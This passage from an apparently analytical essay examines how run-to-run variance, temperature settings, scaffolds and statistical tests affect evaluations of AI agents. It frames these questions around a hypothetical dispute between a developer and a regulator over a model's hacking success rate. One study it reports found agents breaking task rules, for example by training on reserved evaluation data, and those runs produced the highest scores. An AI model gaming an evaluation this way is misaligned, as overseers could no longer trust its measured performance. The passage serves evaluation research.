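Suppose first that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The average score is 50% at both temperatures, but the variance of the question scores rises from 1/12 to 1/4 at the lower temperature, because every score is then 0 or 1. This matters if the questions are a sample from a larger pool, as test questions usually are. With 100 questions, the standard error of the overall score is found by dividing the variance by 100 and taking the square root. It rises from about 2.9 percentage points to 5, so lowering the temperature to make the result steadier also makes it a less precise estimate of the model's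 ability.

The comparison is with an average over many attempts at each question. With k attempts per question at a temperature of 1, the variance is

1/12 + 1/(6k)

One attempt per question gives a per-question variance of 1/4, the same as at a temperature of 0. Five attempts reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points, and more attempts bring it closer to 2.9. At a temperature of 0, extra attempts change nothing. Choosing 0 therefore loses no precision for an evaluator who can run only one attempt per question, but it does for one who can run several.

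The average can move as well. Suppose the model does better on this test, so that high values of x are more common than low ones, with a probability density of 2x. The average score at a temperature of 1 is

∫ x · 2x dx = 2/3

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the model gets every question with x above one half right. These make up 3/4 of the total, so its score rises from 67% to 75% although the model is the same. Didenko and colleagues give the change in variance and the change in average as if they came from one case, but they need these two different assumptions. A set of scores of 0 and 1 that averages 3/4 has a variance of 3/16, not 1/4.

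A temperature of 0 can also bias the score downward. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each of ten such questions right, it will average one correct answer at a temperature of 1 and none at 0. A legal limit of 10% would then apply to the model only at the higher temperature.

Agent tasks are more complicated than true/false questions because a long answer at a temperature of 0 follows a single path, which can fail on a task the model usually solves or succeed on one it usually fails. It is therefore hard to predict whether the score will rise or fall. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview, for example, scores lower at a temperature of 0. If the law concerns what people can do with the model as its developer offers it, the relevant measure is the success rate at the usual temperature.

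### Repeating a run without giving up sampling

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS* and argue that deterministic inference is misleading. In their view, a language model is a distribution over possible outputs, and an evaluator who looks at one output per prompt misses most of it. They report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were reworded or reordered, and that rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when they took many samples and varied the prompts.

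The argument that deterministic inference can hide rare outputs is persuasive. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt in 1% of samples, a test at temperature 0 may never produce that answer, however often the evaluator repeats the test. With 500 independent samples, the evaluator has an over 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

But this is an objection to taking one output per prompt, which deterministic inference doesn't require. Both of the main open-source engines allow exact repetition with random sampling, although Joshi and colleagues define exact repetition, which they call bitwise determinism, as excluding it. vLLM's example of its batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. In SGLang, different seeds give different responses to the same prompt, and each seed gives the same response every time. An evaluator can therefore take 500 samples with 500 seeds,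 and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce any of them.

With deterministic inference, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. An evaluator who sends the same prompt fifty times and forgets to change the seed will get fifty copies of one answer and may mistakenly report them as fifty independent attempts.

Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits, but they want evaluators to prioritize what they call distributional reproducibility. This means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across sets of runs even though individual outputs differ. It is closer than exact repetition to what a claim about a success rate requires.

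Suppose that both parties in the invented case had used deterministic servers with ordinary sampling, and had kept their seeds and tool outputs. The regulator could replay the developer's fifty attempts and get the same 2 successes, which would confirm the developer's record but add no evidence about the model's success rate. The developer could confirm the regulator's 9 successes in the same way. The parties would still have to explain why one set of fifty attempts produced 2 successes and the other produced 9.

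## How much do agent results change from run to run?

On a benchmark of several hundred tasks, an agent's total score typically moves by a few percentage points from run to run. Results on individual tasks are much less stable. In several studies, between a tenth and a quarter of tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to the next. Single answers vary too, but agents have more sources of variation because they take many more steps and depend on machines and networks that don't behave the same way every time.

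### How a small difference grows

An agent reads the output of each command before it chooses the next one. Once the agent issues different commands in two runs, the model has different information about the task in each run, as well as different wording in its earlier replies.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus describe two attempts at the same task in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, running at a temperature of 0, had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web programming framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed which file to look in and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory and read more of the code. The model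 then inserted the method in the wrong place in the first run, which broke the program, but put it in the right place in the second and passed.

One pair of runs cannot prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because the runs could have diverged at any later step. Early splits are normal, though. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 at a temperature of 0. Both positions are within the first 1% of the run, so even at a temperature of 0, nearly the whole run can differ.

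Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, though they did not measure this. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests car infotainment systems, offers a little evidence. Across five runs of each of six scenarios, those that needed one to three navigation steps always ended the same way, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Length can also reduce variation, because an agent will fail every time at a task that is far too long for it. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

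### Causes outside the model

Time limits make results depend on server speed. *SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, warns that a timeout can turn a nearly complete solution into a failure. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, found that the average number of actions in a successful attempt changed by at most 0.4 between runs, while the average duration changed by up to 11 seconds. Limiting actions would therefore probably cause less variation than limiting time.

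The software around the agent changes too. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. One general problem they describe is that test environments drift when outside software changes after a benchmark's release. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on a shared system for testing agents, adds that even minor library updates can subtly alter an agent's behaviour.

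Runs can also affect each other. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud service sometimes reused a container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, and cleared only one directory between runs. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, so a later agent could have started with packages from an earlier run. Nobody can tell which runs this affected, because the logs did not record which container each run used.

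Some attempts fail outright because of infrastructure problems, such as crashed environments and dropped connections. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a different paper from the audit by Buchanan and colleagues with the same main title, excluded about 27% of the attempts in its source data for reasons like these. How an evaluator treats such attempts can change the result more than chance does. If 100 attempts include 27 infrastructure failures and 40 successes, the success rate is 40% of all attempts or 55% of the valid ones. Evaluators sometimes make this choice without knowing it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes agents that failed silently after hitting a provider's request limit, and the harness scored those failures as wrong answers.

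Some of these problems cause systematic error, which repetition would not reveal. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as coding assistants. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1 points out of 100, mainly because of a fault in how an outside provider passed the model's commands to its tools. Once the model worked around the fault, it used the tools successfully.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can move scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Terminal-Bench's developers used the same method to recalibrate version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

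### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* is the largest of these studies. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with automated tests to check whether the agent has fixed each one. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the developer's recommended value. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

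The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
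| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gain of two or three points between single runs of two agents might therefore be due to chance alone.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and in four the standard deviation was higher. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues write that determinism is not achievable in practice. That claim is too strong for the model itself, because vLLM, which they used to run two of the three models, has a batch-invariant mode. They did not separate the variation due to rounding from that due to the tools and the test environment, so it is unclear how much that mode would have helped.

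For Devstral-2, the choice of scaffold made a far larger difference than chance. The model solved about 64% of the tasks with nano-agent and 35% with R2E-Gym. Nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per attempt and R2E-Gym only 100, which may be part of the reason, but the study did not test this. If a developer used one scaffold and a regulator used the other, their results would differ by almost 30 percentage points however many times they repeated their runs.

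At its recommended temperature on R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5, 37.4%, is the expected share of tasks with both a success and a failure in five attempts. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the more capable combination, that share was 27.1%.

These results all come from one kind of task and from open models much less capable than the strongest commercial ones. Neither scaffold shortened or summarised the conversation as it grew. Many agents now do this on long tasks, and it could add more variation.

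### Consistency on individual questions

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separated differences between questions from differences between attempts at the same question. Their measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. It is

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

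where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between attempts at one question. An ICC of 1 means that every question always gets the same result. An ICC near 0 means that the questions hardly differ and nearly all the variation comes from the attempts.

Mustahsan and colleagues gave models with web search 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and much more consistent.

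Their own figures suggest that GPT-4o's attempts disagreed less often than GPT-5's. The variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5, so the formula gives a variance between attempts of about 0.043 and 0.094. The chance that two attempts at the same question disagree is twice that variance, or about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's attempts rarely disagreed because nearly all of them failed, and its ICC was low because almost all the questions were about equally hard for it. The ICC is useful for judging whether a benchmark separates hard questions from easy ones, but a tribunal would learn more from the rate at which attempts disagree.

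On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires a model to combine information from several documents, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the eight set-ups tested (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.496). Here its results on the same question also differed between runs more often than those of GPT-4o with search (roughly 18% against 13%, by the same calculation). Some of this variation may not come from the models, because the study counted any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong and used another language model to mark the answers without checking how consistently it did so.

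### One task, many times

A pass-or-fail score can hide differences in the quality of an agent's work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a task with a continuous score in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Agents received a working program that predicted which US flights would leave late, and had to improve it. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148 on a million flights that no agent saw.

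The main experiment tested three scaffolds with two models, with 52 runs of each of the six combinations under fixed settings. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. An evaluator who compared two scaffolds on the same model, using three runs of each, would rank the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

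The scores varied mainly because the agents wrote programs of different quality. Measurement error explains very little of the variation. In the cases that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked, retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002. The models ran on outside companies' servers, though, so changes on those servers may have contributed to the differences.

With enough runs, the same experiment also detected a real difference. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but comparing one run of each model would still have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

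Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. One combination broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs. An evaluator who ran that combination three times would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no violation.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied only one task, so their numbers should not be applied to others. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the variation between runs roughly halved but still exceeded the differences between combinations.

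### Steady totals, unstable tasks

AgentLens reports a stable overall score but unstable results on individual cases. Podivilov and colleagues ran one model five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and a rude one, for a total of 32 cases. The overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on the formal checks, such as whether the finished code passed its tests, 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time and the other 16 gave mixed results. The published counts imply that any two of the five runs disagreed on about 8 of the 32 cases on average. The index is steadier partly because five of its six components are grades from a language model, which varied less than the formal checks.

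In other benchmarks too, total scores varied less than results on individual tasks. In ComponentBench, one agent passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but its result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times on 28 tasks. Each model's number of passes varied by at most three, but for 17.5% of the combinations of model and task, the five runs included both passes and failures.

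| Study | Tasks or cases | Runs | Variation in the total | Share with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ComponentBench* | 278 | 2 | none | 17.3% |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 28, for each of ten models | 5 | at most 3 passes | 17.5% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32 | 5 | standard deviation 0.94 points | 50% |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 500 | 5 of 10 | standard deviation 1.5 points | 37.4% |

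The last column partly reflects the number of runs, because a task has more chances to change result in five runs than in two. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, compared only two runs, both at a temperature of 0, and found that 11.5% of 980 tasks changed result for one model and 12.7% of 820 for another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) used ten attempts per task. Its agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so about 42% had mixed results.

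Totals stay steady because the changes largely cancel out. When two runs use the same set-up, a task that changes result is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. If F tasks change independently, the standard deviation of the net change is √F tasks. For example, if 100 of 500 tasks change, the total will typically move by about 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. In ComponentBench about 48 tasks changed, half in each direction, so the total did not move.

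### What this suggests for dangerous-capability tests

None of these studies measured a dangerous capability such as breaking into computer networks, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Suites for such capabilities often contain few tasks, and in a small suite, gains and losses on individual tasks cancel out less fully. If a fifth of the tasks change result between two runs, the overall score typically moves by 2 points in a suite of 500 tasks, about 6 points in a suite of 50 and about 14 points in a suite of 10. Averaging several attempts at each task would reduce all three figures.

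The tasks are also long, which can make even a capable agent unreliable. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that usually took more than 100 steps. It notes that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing all twelve. At 80% per checkpoint, the chance would be about 7%, and at 99% about 89%. As an agent becomes more reliable at each step, it will therefore pass through a stage where it completes a long task in about half of its runs, which is when results vary most.

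A regulator is most likely to be in dispute with a developer when a model is approaching a legal limit. A weak model that fails every task will look perfectly consistent, but its successor may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, as GPT-5 did on the GAIA questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong. The earlier model's consistency would then be a poor guide to how repeatable the new model's results are.

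Some evaluators give partial credit for reaching checkpoints, which provides more information about each attempt. But the checkpoints in one attempt are not independent. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, an agent created a customer record in accounting software for a person instead of a company. That mistake caused four later checkpoints to fail, and the agent lost 10 of the 33 available points. An expert who treated every checkpoint as an independent trial would make the result look more precise than it is.

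More attempts help only up to a point. For n tasks with T attempts at each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

Extra attempts at the same tasks shrink only the second term, which comes from variance between attempts. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts, and the evaluator can run 400 attempts in total. Spreading these over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than using only 10. This comparison assumes that the tasks are a sample from a wider capability, such as skill at hacking in general. If the legal rule specifies ten particular tasks, the first term, which comes from variance between tasks, drops out, and repeated attempts at those ten can make the estimate as precise as the parties are willing to pay for.

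## How large a difference between two scores can chance explain?

The size of the difference that chance can explain depends on how many tasks and attempts each party ran, and on what the result is supposed to prove. In the invented case, the developer recorded 2 successes in 50 attempts and the regulator 9 in 50. If both used the same ten tasks and the dispute is about those tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each chose its own ten tasks and the dispute is about hacking ability in general, chance could easily explain it.

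### Two sources of variation

The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use for the variance of an average score comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite pool of similar questions. The score on one attempt at question i is x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the average the model would reach over infinitely many attempts at that question and ε_i is the chance deviation from that average on one attempt. With n questions and T attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where σ_b² is the variance of the x_i and σ_w² is the average variance of the ε_i. The standard error is the square root of this variance. If each attempt either passes or fails and the overall success rate is p, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to p(1 − p).

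To estimate this standard error without separating the two parts, an evaluator can average the attempts at each task, then divide the standard deviation of those n averages by √n. A common mistake is to treat all nT attempts as independent and use √(p(1 − p)/(nT)) instead. Miller warns against this because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Mustahsan and colleagues give both the correct formula and the mistaken one in the same paper.

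If only the tasks in the test matter, the standard error is √(σ_w²/(nT)). *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) calculates its error bars this way. It compares each run with the average for its own task, so differences in difficulty between tasks do not widen the error bars.

For a fixed set of tasks, the formula that treats all attempts as independent overstates the uncertainty. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which the same small coding agent made four attempts at each of 128 tasks. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. The independent-attempts formula gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points for a session's success rate, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01, because 93 of the 128 tasks ended the same way in all eight attempts.

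NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The estimates of the two may be almost identical, but the error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The paper also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This regression produces narrower error bars for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions.

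### The simple tests

Suppose for now that the invented case consists of 100 independent attempts. A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true success rates were equal. That frequency is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This convention is not a legal standard of proof, and the p-value is not the probability that the two rates are equal.

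Fisher's exact test treats the 11 successes as fixed and counts the ways they could fall among the 100 attempts. In about 5.1% of them, one party or the other gets nine or more. The p-value is therefore 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The simple normal test divides the gap by its standard error, using the combined success rate of 11%:

z = (0.18 − 0.04) / √(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.14 / 0.0626 ≈ 2.24

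A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a z of 2.24 to about 0.025. If a rule required significance at 5%, the regulator would win with this test and lose with Fisher's on the same data.

Neither the normal test nor Fisher's test is ideal for samples this small, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal test for large samples. In their simulations, error bars based on the theorem were too narrow for evals with few questions, and Fisher's test was too cautious. Even with 100 questions, error bars that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

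To compare two models, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before updating on the results. In the invented case, it gives a 98.6% probability that the regulator's rate is higher than the developer's. This result favours the regulator, but it doesn't settle which test to use, because a party that picks a method after seeing the data will pick the one that suits it.

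The same problem affects the error bars on each party's result. The table compares the normal interval with the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal test would not reject when its variance is calculated from that rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single success rate.

| Result | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
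|---|---|---|
| Developer, 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Regulator, 9 of 50 | 7.4% to 28.6% | 9.8% to 30.8% |

The developer's normal interval includes negative success rates, which are impossible, and ends below the legal limit of 10%. The developer's Wilson interval extends well past the limit. An expert who used the normal interval could wrongly tell the tribunal that the runs put the model safely below the limit. If the model had no successes, the normal interval would shrink to a single point at zero, which is a serious fault when a developer claims that its model cannot do a task.

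### Same tasks or new tasks

The fifty attempts in each test were five attempts at each of ten tasks, so they were not independent. If half of the total variance, p(1 − p) = 0.0979, lies between tasks and half between attempts at the same task, σ_b² and σ_w² are both about 0.049.

If both parties used the same ten tasks and the question is whether their results on those tasks differ, only the variance between attempts counts. The standard error of the gap is

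√(2 × 0.049 / 50) ≈ 0.044

and z is 0.14 / 0.044, or about 3.2. The p-value falls to roughly 0.002. The task set can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both parties.

If each party drew its own ten tasks and the question is how capable the model is across the whole domain, one party may simply have drawn easier tasks. The standard error becomes

√(2 × (0.049/10 + 0.049/50)) ≈ 0.108

so z is about 1.3 and the p-value about 0.2. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

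The assumption that half the variance lies between tasks is a guess, though a reasonable one. Mustahsan and colleagues measured shares between 30% and 77% on GAIA, depending on the model and question difficulty. The share was much higher in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer. OpenAI's Astra fully solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in some runs and six in none, so over 90% of the variance in full solutions lay between tasks. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares.

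| Share of variance between tasks | Same ten tasks | Separate sets of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | z = 2.2, p = 0.025 | z = 2.2, p = 0.025 |
| 30% | z = 2.7, p = 0.007 | z = 1.5, p = 0.13 |
| 50% | z = 3.2, p = 0.002 | z = 1.3, p = 0.20 |
| 77% | z = 4.7, p < 0.0001 | z = 1.1, p = 0.27 |

The choice between the two columns matters far more than the choice between Fisher's test and the normal test. With separate tasks, a between-task share of 8% is enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

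A regulator might also use the developer's ten tasks to argue that its own better scaffold brings out more of the model's ability on tasks in general. This case falls between the two columns. Using the same tasks removes some of the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen, because a task that is hard with one scaffold is usually hard with the other. But the new scaffold may happen to help more on these ten tasks than it would on others. Miller handles this by calculating the difference between the two scores on each task and using the standard error of those differences. If the task success rates under the two scaffolds have a correlation of 0.5, z is about 1.7. If the correlation is 1, z returns to 3.2.

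The pool of tasks may also be limited. Suppose the law lists 20 tasks and each party draws ten at random. The standard correction for a finite pool multiplies the between-task term by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of tasks drawn and N is the size of the pool. Here that halves the term, which also gives a z of about 1.7. If both parties ran all 20 tasks, the between-task term would be zero.

### Why these figures are rough

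With only ten tasks, neither the normal approximation nor any estimate of the between-task variance is reliable. An exact calculation is possible if the question is only about these ten tasks, but it needs the results for each task.

Suppose all the successes came from two of the ten tasks. The developer succeeded once in five attempts on each, while the regulator succeeded five times on the first and four times on the second. This pattern puts almost exactly half of the variance between tasks, as assumed above. If we shuffle the results between the parties within each task, keeping each task's total fixed, the p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which one party ends up with nine or more successes. It is 0.0068, about four times the normal approximation's 0.0016 but still far below the 0.051 from Fisher's test on the totals.

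Most of the approximations in the table probably overstate the evidence in a similar way. For example, in a comparison of differences across ten tasks, the usual small-sample correction raises the significance threshold from a z of 1.96 to 2.26.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that ordinary error bars can fail badly when a test has few independent parts. Qiu studied mathematics problems generated from templates, where problems from the same template differed only in details such as names and numbers. A template is comparable to a task, and problems from one template are comparable to repeated attempts at that task. Scores on a test of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% error bars contained the true score only 51% of the time.

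Survey statisticians summarise this loss of precision with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ the share of variance that lies between groups. With five attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. For a question about the whole domain, each party's fifty attempts are worth about 17 independent ones.

Resampling the data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Qiu tried repeatedly redrawing whole templates from the test's own results, but with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten are too few to show how much templates vary. Using an estimate of ρ from separate data raised the figure to 93%. A tribunal might likewise accept earlier results on the same suite as evidence of how much its tasks differ, although ρ depends on the model as well as the test.

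### How many runs are enough

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many runs each of two agents needs for a comparison to detect a true difference. The formula is

runs = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. The two z values set the error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84. The standard deviations below are the lowest, median and highest that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

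| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the two figures rise to 14 and 53.

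Each of these runs covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so nine runs meant 4,500 attempts. The table doesn't apply to small suites. In the invented case, the score from one run through the ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so by the same formula each party would need 31 runs to detect a 5-point difference. A single task with a continuous score can require just as many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the scaffolds apart in their flight-delay experiment would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

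These calculations apply only to a fixed set of tasks. Extra runs help less when the question is about the wider domain, because they leave σ_b²/n unchanged. If the two parties in the invented case had used separate sets of ten tasks and made a million attempts at each task, the standard error of the gap would have fallen only from 10.8 points to 9.9, and a 14-point gap would have had a z of 1.4. If each party had instead spread the same fifty attempts over 50 different tasks, z would have been 2.2.

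With the ρ of 0.74 in Qiu's results, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap of a given size. Under the assumptions of the invented case, with five attempts per task and separate sets of tasks, each party would need about 48 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points. Smaller gaps require many more tasks. In Miller's example, where two models answer the same questions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

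### Choosing the best run

All these error rates assume that the parties report every run. If the model's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of 9 or more successes in 50 attempts is about 6%. If the regulator runs five sets of 50 attempts and reports only the highest score, the chance that the reported score is 9 or more rises to 26%.

A developer has the opposite incentive. The chance of 2 or fewer successes is about 11% for one set, but 45% for the lowest of five. If both parties pick the set that suits them, the developer can report 2 or fewer and the regulator 9 or more nearly 12% of the time. Without selection, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

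In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, keeping the best of three rule-abiding runs, instead of taking one, typically raised the score by 0.0081. The averages of the best and worst combinations differed by 0.0095. Someone who compared the best of three runs for one combination with a single run of another could therefore create a gap almost as large as any real one in the experiment. Keeping the best run is sensible for a team that wants a good program, but it gives a biased estimate of how well the agent usually performs.

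Reporting only the best run is more misleading when some runs break the rules, because the best run is disproportionately likely to be one of them. The highest score in that experiment was 0.8293, but it fell to 0.7695 once Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded the runs that had broken the rules.

Choosing among measures has a similar effect. A party might calculate pass@1, pass@5, pass^5, partial credit and the success rate on the hardest tasks, then report whichever shows a significant difference. If the five tests were independent and there were no real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

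1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With ten independent tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. Measures calculated from the same runs are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5% unless the tests all give the same result. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each would need a p-value below 0.01. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

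A correction for multiple tests works only if the expert knows how many tests the party tried. If the expert doesn't know, new runs with the measure chosen in advance are better evidence than any adjustment to the old results.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

A developer may respond to a re-test by noting that the difference is not significant. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two results agree, because a small test often misses real differences. If the parties in the invented case used separate sets of ten tasks and the true gap were 14 points, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

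The interval for the gap is more informative. Miller calculates it as the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With separate tasks, it runs from −7 to 35 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no difference and with a regulator's rate 35 points above the developer's.

A party that wants to show agreement needs an equivalence test. The expert starts from the assumption that the two rates differ by at least some margin, instead of the usual assumption that they are equal, and looks for evidence that the gap is smaller. The expert chooses the margin before seeing the data, calculates a 90% interval for the gap and declares the results equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A 90% interval is usual because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

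For example, suppose the equivalence margin is 5 points either way and two parties record 2 and 3 successes in 50 independent attempts each. The gap is only 2 points, but its 90% interval runs from about −5 to 9, so the results are neither significantly different nor demonstrably equivalent. With 16 and 24 successes in 400 attempts each, the rates would be the same, but the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5, which is within the margin, so the parties could claim equivalence.

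The two tests also give developers different incentives. A developer who can rely on "no significant difference" benefits from a small, noisy re-test, because it will rarely find a significant difference. A developer who has to prove equivalence has a reason to use more tasks and more runs, because noise makes equivalence harder to show. Someone still has to set the margin by deciding how large a difference in success rates matters for the legal duty in question, since statistics cannot determine that.

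## What does one success, or a series of failures, prove?

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, however often it fails on other attempts. A series of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time still has about an 8% chance of failing fifty times in a row. A 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

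### The argument from one success

An existence claim needs only one success because anything that has happened must have been possible. The argument has three premises:

1. The attempt that the harness scored as a success really was one.
2. The model achieved it by itself, without a leaked answer or human help.
3. The conditions of the attempt match those that the law is concerned with.

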